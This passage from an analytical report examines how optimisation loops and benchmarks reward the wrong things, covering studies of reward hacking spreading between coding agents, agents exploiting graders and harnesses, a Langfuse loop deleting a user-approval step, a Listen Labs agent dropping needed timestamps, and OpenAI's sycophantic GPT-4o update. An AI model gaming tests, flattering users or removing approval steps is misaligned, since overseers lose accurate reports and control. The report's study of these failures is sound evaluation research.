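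The zeros for KernelBench do not rule out successful exploits. An attack counted as successful only if the harness reported a speed-up of at least 12, so an exploit that faked a speed-up of 3 would not appear in the table, although a loop that keeps any improvement would keep it. Even by that definition, no successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The attackers also wrote their kernels without seeing the repaired harness or learning whether they had passed, and Zhong, Segal and colleagues reused the same kernels to score every version of the harness. These conditions match a one-off evaluation, but an agent in an optimisation loop gets a score after each attempt and can often read the harness. The loop's own hacker came closest to that position, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

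The repairs therefore held against stronger models that attacked blind, but nobody has shown that they would hold against a model that could adapt. Editing the checks cannot repair some tasks. For example, one Terminal Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the test environment, this leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion.

### How one accepted exploit spreads

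When several agents work on the same program, every change the harness accepts becomes an example for the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the effects in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem came from *ImpossibleBench* and had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

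Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

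Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the code cheated. This may be because the code showed them how to get past a test that honest programs always failed.

Warnings from other agents worked best before the harness had accepted anything. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also placed single cheats in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

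The habit carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for an ordinary optimisation loop. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and an honest agent could not get its work accepted. An agent trying to speed up a program usually has honest improvements available.

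Other evidence suggests that the spread is not limited to Vaid's set-up. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they exploited a test program, then gave the models' code to other agents as examples for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the exploit in 52% of its submissions when given three examples from one of these models, and in 85% when given ten. GPT-5.5 hardly ever adopted it. This looks like the reverse of Vaid's ranking, but the two studies tested different versions of the companies' models, so neither supports a general conclusion about a company.

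An unplanned exploit arose when Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through the agents' shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

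A keep-if-better loop marks the highest-scoring change as accepted and builds further work on it, which are the conditions in which Vaid's agents cheated most. Vaid recommends labelling a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected exploits from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this. Restoring the previous version after a failed attempt removes the exploit from the program, but agents that read one another's runs can still copy the exploit if its code remains in the log.

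## Product qualities that the score leaves out

An optimisation loop can make a product worse by sacrificing a quality that the score leaves out, even if its measurements are accurate, its test cases are fresh and its harness is protected. This risk is greater for products than for speed benchmarks because people want many things from a product.

### Why one number is rarely enough

Teams that need a single score for a product often add up several measures with fixed weights. Langfuse, a company whose software helps developers monitor and test AI applications, did this when it ran a loop on a set of written instructions for coding agents. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* gives the formula:

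score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × efficiency

The weights determine how much of one quality a loop should give up for another. With these weights, it should accept a change that lowers correctness by 0.1 if the change raises efficiency by more than 0.25. Whether that is a good trade depends on the user, and most users have probably never thought about it.

Standard measures involve such choices too. The F-beta score, which is common for detection tasks, combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases detected). Someone has to choose the value of β, which sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

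Some judgements cannot be expressed as scores. Listen Labs, which uses AI to interview people for market research, improves its written reports by having a language model compare two versions and pick the better one. The company's *Autoresearch At Listen* points out that such a judge could prefer report A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can match those preferences. An optimisation loop that followed them could accept three changes in a row, each judged an improvement, and end up with the report it started with.

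Other qualities are missing from the score because nobody thought of them. People seldom write a test for something that has always worked, such as a program asking permission before it changes their files, and they notice it only when it stops.

### Rewarding the part of a job that can be measured

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure and reward part of the work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills the tests covered.

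Their model of a home-repair contractor makes the argument exact. The contractor puts effort t₁ into things the owner cannot measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and t₂ into something measurable, such as finishing on time. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The contractor's costs depend only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, so an hour can go to either.
- The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how it is divided.
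- The unmeasured part is essential. If t₁ is zero, the job is worth nothing to the owner, however punctual it is.

Suppose the owner pays a bonus for punctuality. An hour spent on t₁ now earns no bonus and takes as much effort as an hour on t₂, so the contractor puts all the effort into t₂ and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor works less in total but divides the time as the owner asks. If the job is worth √(t₁t₂), for instance, 40 hours split evenly are worth 20, while 50 hours spent entirely on punctuality are worth 0. The fixed wage is therefore better, even though punctuality can be measured and the contractor responds to the bonus.

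The conclusion is weaker when the assumptions fail. If the owner can live with a rude contractor, a bonus may be worth paying. If effort on the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, rewarding the measured work encourages both.

A rule that keeps only higher-scoring patches is like a very strong bonus for a coding agent. Listen Labs found that agents told to optimise a metric went from "helpful-assistant" mode to "radical-optimizer" mode, much as a contractor shifts effort towards the work that earns a bonus. A loop can produce the same shift even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If some patches happen to raise the score by sacrificing an unmeasured quality, the loop will keep them more often than others.

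Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give the rest to the other. In software, this would mean letting an optimisation loop edit only code whose important qualities the score covers, such as a database query that must return the same rows as before.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If quality i has a true weight of wᵢ and a weight of rᵢ in the evaluation, the agent acts as though its weight were

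- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Qualities outside the evaluation get too little effort whenever λ is above zero.

Qualities that the score includes can also get too little effort. In an example with λ equal to 1/2, there are three qualities, each with a true weight of 1 and each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation gives the first a weight of 9, the second 1.2 and the third 0. The agent then spends about 94% of its effort on the first quality, 5% on the second and 1% on the third. This is a counterexample to one of Wang and Huang's corollaries, which holds that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its evaluation weight exceeds its true weight. The second quality meets that condition but gets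 about 5% of the effort, instead of the one-third share that the true weights imply.

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations cover a shrinking share of qualities as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950. Their proof assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs. It also counts qualities without weighting them by importance, so low coverage need not mean great harm.

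### What happens to omitted qualities in the long run

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens if an optimiser pursues an incomplete objective indefinitely. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The optimiser maximises a fixed objective that depends on fewer than L attributes.

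Their first theorem states that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the optimiser could still improve the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured one.

The second theorem gives a condition under which that becomes a disaster. Call a state acceptable if resources allow it and its utility is at least u. The condition is that for every u, the acceptable states form a compact set, which here means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit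 of a measured attribute adds less utility than the last, typically produce this condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they measure only the first two. As the system optimises these, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers measure.

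A smaller example shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose utility is ln x + ln y, the budget is x + y ≤ 10, and the score is x alone.

| State (x, y) | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the start | 2 | 1.39 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 2.77 |
| (9.5, 0.5) | 9.5 | 1.56 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| (5, 5), the best possible | 5 | 3.22 |

From (2, 2), a loop can raise x to 8 without reducing y, because the budget has room. Utility doubles, so this is a real gain. After that, each increase in x requires an equal cut in y. At (8, 2), utility rises by about 1/8 per unit of x gained but falls by about 1/2 per unit of y lost. The score keeps rising as utility falls, and beyond x ≈ 9.58 the result is worse than the starting point.

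A team that compared the score with users' opinions at x = 4, 6 and 8 would have found that they agreed every time, but only because the budget still had room. Early agreement therefore does not show that a score will remain reliable. In software, that room often comes from waste, such as the unneeded files in Shopify's build. Removing waste does not harm other qualities, so a loop's first gains may be real even if its score leaves out a great deal.

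The score also doesn't reward raising y, which the loop would have to do to reach the best state, (5, 5). A guardrail that kept y at 2 or above would stop the loop at (8, 2), which is much better than the start but worse than (5, 5).

The final utility depends on how far y can fall. If y cannot go below 1, the loop finishes at (9, 1) with a utility of 2.20, which is past the peak but still better than the start. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, raises this objection to the second theorem, which guarantees a loss only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Neth also argues that the compactness condition is too strict, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and optimising a proxy can do damage even when utility has such a limit.

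Neth suggests a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted quality is above its minimum today and every possible state with that quality at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, it holds if y can fall below about 0.42 and fails if y cannot go below 1. A product team could ask, for each quality its score omits, whether any improvement in the score could make up for losing that quality entirely.

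Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented their paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The published summary of the reviews, NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), was favourable but included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorems describe an endless process and do not specify how soon the harm begins, whereas a real optimisation loop may stop after a few dozen experiments.

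### Amazon's book codes

A team at Amazon noticed early that its score left out a product quality. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments run over twelve weeks with two loops modelled on Karpathy's. Both loops improved parts of a book recommendation system, and in both the agent could see the evaluator's output but not change the evaluator's code.

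One loop gave each of several million books a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belong to one broad group, books that also share the second code belong to a narrower group within it, and so on, rather like the sections and shelves of a bookshop. The main score was

weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarity of the books within groups at the first three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise coherence simply by making more codes available. More codes mean smaller groups, and the books in a small group are more alike. At the deeper levels, groups shrank to a single book each, which made the hierarchy unusable.

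The team responded by adding a guardrail on the number of levels and a measure of how usable the groups were. There were now three criteria: coherence, genre purity (how far a group keeps to one genre) and median group size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, no version met all three. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict is built into the problem and that no tuning will remove it. The failed search supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the agent could change the settings and the model's architecture but not the training script. The team then designed a separate processing step that runs after the model and was outside what the agent could change.

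Coherence improved from 0.348, for a version that engineers had tuned by hand for two or three days, to 0.735 for the best version. Assigning codes at random gives 0.26. It is hard to tell how much of this rise made the hierarchy better. Most of it came in the first phase, when coherence reached 0.691, partly because the set of codes was enlarged. In a later phase, the best score fell to 0.633, partly because the genre-purity constraint had ruled out this way of raising it. The highest score came after a person decided to describe books by customers' behaviour as well as by content.

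The second loop trained a model to find similar books. Its score, Recall@6, is how often the six books most similar to a customer's purchase include the next book that customer bought. Four engineer-weeks of manual tuning had reached 3.79%, and the loop raised this to 6.90% on the best of 11 test dates. The average over all 11 dates was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the hand-tuned result.

This loop also improved catalogue coverage, which its score left out. The purchase data covered only about 17% of the catalogue, and the hand-tuned version ignored the other books. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap in statistics included with its instructions. It added a fallback that placed the missing books using only their text, which increased coverage by a factor of 5.8. Agents therefore do not always neglect what the score omits, at least when the information they are given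 reveals it. But there is a trade-off between coverage and recall, so a loop that judged changes only by recall might have rejected this one.

Chandran and colleagues use the term "metric fixation" for optimising a metric without questioning it. They maintain that the second loop could not suffer from it because it had only one score, but the coverage gap suggests that it could. When there is only one score, no other score can conflict with it, so a neglected quality is harder to notice.

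These results all come from recorded data. Amazon had begun live pilots of both systems, but the team had not yet checked either score against what customers do.

### Missing approvals and missing timestamps

Langfuse and Listen Labs both read the changes their agents had made and found product qualities that their scores had left out. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and contain few figures, although the failures they describe are unflattering.

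Langfuse gave a coding agent instructions for moving a customer's prompts (the texts that direct a language model) from the customer's program into Langfuse's system. The harness tested each version of the instructions on six small programs. After 14 experiments, the score had risen from 0.35 to 0.824.

The biggest single gain came from deleting the step in which the agent presents its plan and waits for the user's approval. The harness had no user to approve the plan, so the agent never started work. Deleting the step raised correctness on the first three test programs from 0 to 1 in one experiment. In real use, the agent would now rewrite a customer's code without asking.

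| Change to the instructions | Why it suited the score | Effect in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the approval step | Nobody in the harness could approve | Users cannot review the plan |
| Stopped fetching current documentation | Fewer steps, so higher efficiency | Instructions go out of date unnoticed |
| Replaced Langfuse's Python library with direct web requests | The library would not install in the test environment | Clumsier code with more room for error |
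| Deleted the sections on two features | No test program used them | The agent cannot help with those features |
| Added a prominent warning about double braces | The agent kept using single ones | Fewer faulty prompts |
| Required a full list of prompts before any edits | The agent had been missing some | More complete migrations |

More test programs would have protected the two deleted features, but testing the approval step would have required a simulated user. Neither kind of test would have caught the documentation change, because it causes problems only when Langfuse next updates its product. The engineers reviewed all the changes and kept some of them. Langfuse gives no score for the resulting version, which could well score lower than 0.824 and still be better for customers.

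*AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, a later Langfuse article (Verheyden, 2026), uses the experiment as an example of an incomplete target. Verheyden adds that a target also becomes outdated, because a team's idea of good behaviour changes as it watches the product in use.

At Listen Labs, an optimisation loop worked on a program that identifies which emotions a person shows in an interview video, and when. The hand-labelled benchmark tested only which emotions were present. The agent removed the timestamp predictions, and the F-beta score rose by a few percentage points. According to the company, the agent knew that other code needed the timestamps.

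Another loop improved an assistant that answers clients' questions about their interview data. The assistant had often refused to cite figures in the required format, and the loop nearly eliminated this fault by drastically shortening the assistant's instructions and clarifying the format. But the agent also tended to cut the instructions for chart types that no test covered, which damaged other features. Only a test or a careful reader could distinguish the harmful cuts from the helpful ones.

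Listen Labs tried two remedies. The cleaner one is to write a test for every feature, but the tests need upkeep and add work to each run, and a full run already took about two hours. The other is to tell the agent not to remove features, which worked "reasonably well" when the instructions named the features.

The company also got real gains where the score closely reflected the goal. Some database queries became more than twice as fast. Even there, the fastest version was sometimes so complicated that engineers rejected it or tidied it up by hand.

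### A chatbot update that users liked

The same problem occurred with OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, where people rather than a program decided what to keep. The update made the GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks.

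OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring each response with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included other changes, such as to memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes.

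Before the launch, the signals looked like this:

- Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
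- None of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

Users of the new version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that cites four employees and was reprinted by Khaleej Times. Slingshot AI's loop optimised a similar measure for its mental-health chatbot. Both helpful and flattering chatbots bring people back, so a higher return rate doesn't show that a chatbot has become more helpful.

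OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April because its test results were good, despite a vague unease about it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The company then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or flaws in personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add evaluations of sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. The testers were right this time, but we can't tell from one post-mortem how often such unease is a false alarm. Blocking every update that felt slightly off to someone would also block good ones.

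*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one response, so it can miss the harm from constant agreement, which may take many conversations to appear.

The episode did not settle how much warmth a chatbot should have. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default could not suit them all. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of users, still used GPT-4o daily. The protest shows that some people will count a cooler, more candid model as a loss. It does not show that the April update was right, because OpenAI had already made the model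 they were defending less sycophantic.

### Whether to use proxies at all

Neth concludes from the theory that any utility function simple enough to write down leaves out some of what people value, so maximising it will eventually do harm. Neth sees this as a problem for any attempt to make decisions by maximising a number, including cost-benefit analysis and policies that aim only at raising GDP.

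*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes cases in which organisations that weren't using AI caused harm by pursuing a metric. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a measure of long-term relationships, and pressed its staff so hard to raise the number that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Some hospitals in England cancelled scheduled operations so that they could move staff to the emergency department and meet its waiting-time targets.

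The usual reply is that people who give up a crude measure fall back on their own judgement, which may be worse. Thomas and Uminsky accept a version of this, writing that data can help people "move beyond gut instincts or hunches". They don't test the claim, and the cases in this report support both sides. Luu's first impression of the "caveman mode" prompting trick was much too favourable, and repeated runs corrected it. But OpenAI's testers sensed a fault that had not shown up in the company's measurements. Amazon's agents beat four weeks of work by engineers, but only on the score that the agents were optimising, so that result cannot show whether measurement or judgement is more reliable.

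The two-quality example suggests that both sides can be right at different stages. Someone who ignores the score and improves both qualities by feel might move from (2, 2) to (4, 3), which gives a utility of 2.48. A loop that measures only x does better if it stops at (8, 2), with 2.77, and worse if it continues to (9.5, 0.5), with 1.56. Neth's argument concerns the long run, and Neth agrees that optimising a proxy can raise utility for a while and even leave it above its starting point at the end.

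The result then depends heavily on knowing when to stop or change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the objective so that it tracks whatever matters most at the time. In the example, a little more y is worth four times as much as a little more x at (8, 2), so the team should switch the score to y until a little more of either is worth the same, at (5, 5). They prove that a version of this method reaches the best state, under assumptions that include holding the other attributes constant. Neth objects that the method requires people to measure the qualities they left out of the score, which they often left out because they could not measure them.

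Neth suggests building the best proxy available, optimising it, and stopping as soon as things get worse. This requires only a sense of whether the product is improving or declining, but that can be hard to judge if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. OpenAI recognised its mistake within three days, when a very large number of people were using the model. If Langfuse had shipped instructions that no longer included checking the current documentation, nothing would have gone wrong until the product changed, long after the loop that caused the fault had finished.

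## Inflated scores in the evaluation of AI models

Companies that develop AI models also run keep-if-better loops, though these are slow and involve many people. They try out training data, versions of the model and supporting software, and keep what scores well on benchmarks. The published score comes from what they kept, so it can be too high even if nobody cheated.

### Honest choices that raise a score

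Suppose a team trains a model on each of two data mixtures and keeps the one that gives the higher score on a coding benchmark. The score alone doesn't show whether that data taught the model to program better or only to handle the few software projects from which the benchmark takes its tasks. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports hearing that AI companies buy environments in which models practise tasks, and that this practice improves the models "sometimes in a generalizable way and sometimes not". Max Bittker, who runs a company that makes such environments, told him that Chinese models do well on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes from real software projects, but worse on novel tasks.

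Repeated internal testing can inflate scores by chance. For example, if a model has an even chance of solving each of 150 tasks in a 500-task benchmark, and always solves or always fails each of the others, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. A team that tests 20 equally good versions once each and publishes the best result will overstate the model's ability by about 2.3 points on average.

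A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the scaffold around it. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.0% with one scaffold and 81.8% with another. Scores on such benchmarks measure the model and scaffold together, and a company is free to publish the best pairing it has found.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective release attracted the most attention at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

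*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the Arena let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In a test on the real leaderboard, submitting more private variants gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

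The fake share of a 100-point gain would depend on why the variants score differently. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone, so the top scorer among ten identical models would look about 17 points better than it is. Luck alone would produce a 100-point gain only if each variant had received fewer than 30 votes. A gain that large must therefore come mostly from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

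LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, made a similar objection to the simulation in its public reply. It also said that it invited all developers to submit more models for testing, and that the process was not unfair just because one developer chose to submit more tests than another. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the scores are due to luck, particularly if the released model's score comes from fresh votes. But a company that tests ten variants can still pick the one that Arena voters like best, which a rival that tests only one cannot do. A model selected this way is not necessarily more useful, since OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had also pleased the people who tested it.

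### Meta-Harness and automatic scaffold tuning

Engineers have long tuned scaffolds by hand. The blog post *Meta-Harness* describes several days of this work on Proceda, an open-source scaffold for carrying out standard operating procedures. Proceda's developer repeatedly ran the benchmark SOP-Bench, had Claude Code analyse the failures and improved the scaffold, eventually reaching the best score. The developer later regretted not automating the loop.

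The post takes its title from a system that does automate it. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for what is here called the scaffold. The system edits a Python program that sets the model's prompts and decides which past examples to retrieve, what to remember and when to call the model. The model's weights stay fixed. In each round, a coding agent reads the earlier scaffolds, their scores and full logs from running them, and writes new ones. A separate program tests these on a "search set" of tasks and stores the results. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

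The search optimises the average score on the search set, and it can also track how much text each scaffold feeds to the model. The agent can go back to any earlier attempt, whereas Karpathy's loop requires building on the best version so far. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

| Test | What was new to the search | Tuned scaffold | Best alternative listed |
|---|---|---|---|
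| Three text-classification datasets | The test examples | 48.6% | 40.9% |
| Nine other classification datasets | The datasets | 73.1% | 70.2% |
| 200 olympiad-level maths problems, average of five models | The problems and four of the models | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | No new tasks | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No new tasks | 37.6% | 35.5% |

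Only part of the classification gain carried over to other datasets. The tuned scaffold beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on the datasets used in the search and by 2.9 points on nine others, where it came first or joint first on six. Scores during the search gave a more favourable impression than either test. The best candidate reached 56.7% on the search set, while the selected scaffold scored 48.6% on the test examples, which may also have been harder.

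In maths, the search developed a method for choosing solved problems to show the model as examples, using a single small model to score candidates. The method helped all four models that the search had not used, by about 5 points on average over showing no examples. This is good evidence that the method transfers between models, but weaker evidence that the search was worthwhile, because the best standard retrieval method came within 0.7 points, or between one and two problems out of 200.

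Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that they used to report results. They defend this as standard practice on a benchmark too small to split, and say they checked the scaffolds for task-specific text. Each task is worth 1.1 percentage points, so the lead with Haiku is about two tasks. They could not reproduce the 81.8% result with Opus from its public code. The agent also mentions lessons from an earlier search in its log, so the final run was not the first to use feedback from this benchmark.

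Even so, the winning change looks useful beyond the benchmark. The scaffold now lists the machine's files, programming languages and installation tools before the agent starts work. The first six candidates changed prompts or how the agent finishes a task, and all scored below the starting scaffold. The agent revising the scaffold concluded that adding information was safer than changing how it worked. Lee and colleagues argue that coding models tend to write coherent methods, and that hard-coded answers are easy to spot in a program. But agents do sometimes hard-code answers, as with the "compiler" in *SpecBench* that looked up stored outputs.

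A stricter test of a related method gave disappointing results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold tuning with simply letting the agent try each task several times. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, and a budget of five attempts per task. When the methods could use the results of the benchmark's tests, the averages over three models were as follows:

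| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 67.6% |
| One attempt with the tuned scaffold | 69.7% |
| Best of five attempts, with tuning | 79.0% |
| Best of five independent attempts, no tuning | 82.0% |
| Best of five attempts, each revising the last, no tuning | 87.1% |

Tuning the scaffold raised scores on single attempts by only about two points, even on the tasks used for tuning. Most of the apparent benefit came from giving the agent five attempts to pass, and the agent could use those attempts better without any change to the scaffold. Wang and colleagues also found that the tuned scaffolds generalised only to a limited extent when tested on tasks that were not used for tuning.

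Long games were an exception. Adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and by 11% on another. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. But these results come from adapting to one game at a time, so they don't show that the resulting scaffolds would help elsewhere.

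Other experiments suggest that transfer depends on how similar the new tasks are to those used for tuning. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a loop tuned a scaffold for four rounds on three tasks in optimising computer systems. The gain was largest on those three tasks. It carried over to other tasks of the same family and to another model, but was not clearly present on unrelated tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank or vanished on new tasks, and therefore tunes on five benchmarks at once.

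Reporting the best score from such a search can add to the inflation. *HarnessX* (2026) found improvements in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, averaging 14.5 points, but measured them using the highest accuracy reached. One of its benchmarks has only 55 tasks. If the outcome of 20 of them were a coin toss, the best of ten rounds would score about 6 points above average without any change to the scaffold. Luck of that size could explain a small gain, but not the largest one reported, which was 44 points for a small model.

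### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also lose its value when models have already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes and other changes from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the change, and must write code that passes tests it cannot see.

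OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. Its tests reject some correct solutions, and the leading models were trained on some of the problems and solutions.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one case, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the task had not asked for.

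These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult, not to all 500. If none of the 82 were solvable, a model without prior knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left for genuine improvement.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

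To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to draw out memorised text from each model. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a task's identifying number.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development. Its evidence clearly shows that contamination gives models an advantage on some tasks, but doesn't show how much of any model's total score is due to memory. The case for dropping the benchmark is still strong, because faulty tests and contamination together make small differences between top scores impossible to interpret.

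The company recommended that developers report results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro until better tests exist. It found contamination there too, but it was less frequent and less severe, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. In the longer run, the company favours benchmarks that experts write privately. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for that benchmark.

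Researchers tuning scaffolds still use the benchmark. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes a scaffold on 50 of the benchmark's tasks and tests it on the other 450. This prevents the tuning loop from fitting to the test tasks, but the model inside the scaffold may have memorised them during training.

### How a few tasks decide a ranking

When two models are close, most tasks in a benchmark don't help distinguish them. Luu examined results from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with about 100 pass-or-fail tasks, each run four times. The best models solved most tasks either every time or almost never, so the few remaining tasks determined their ranking. According to Luu, replacing one of these tasks could swap the top two models, and replacing a few could put Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, which had seemed much better.

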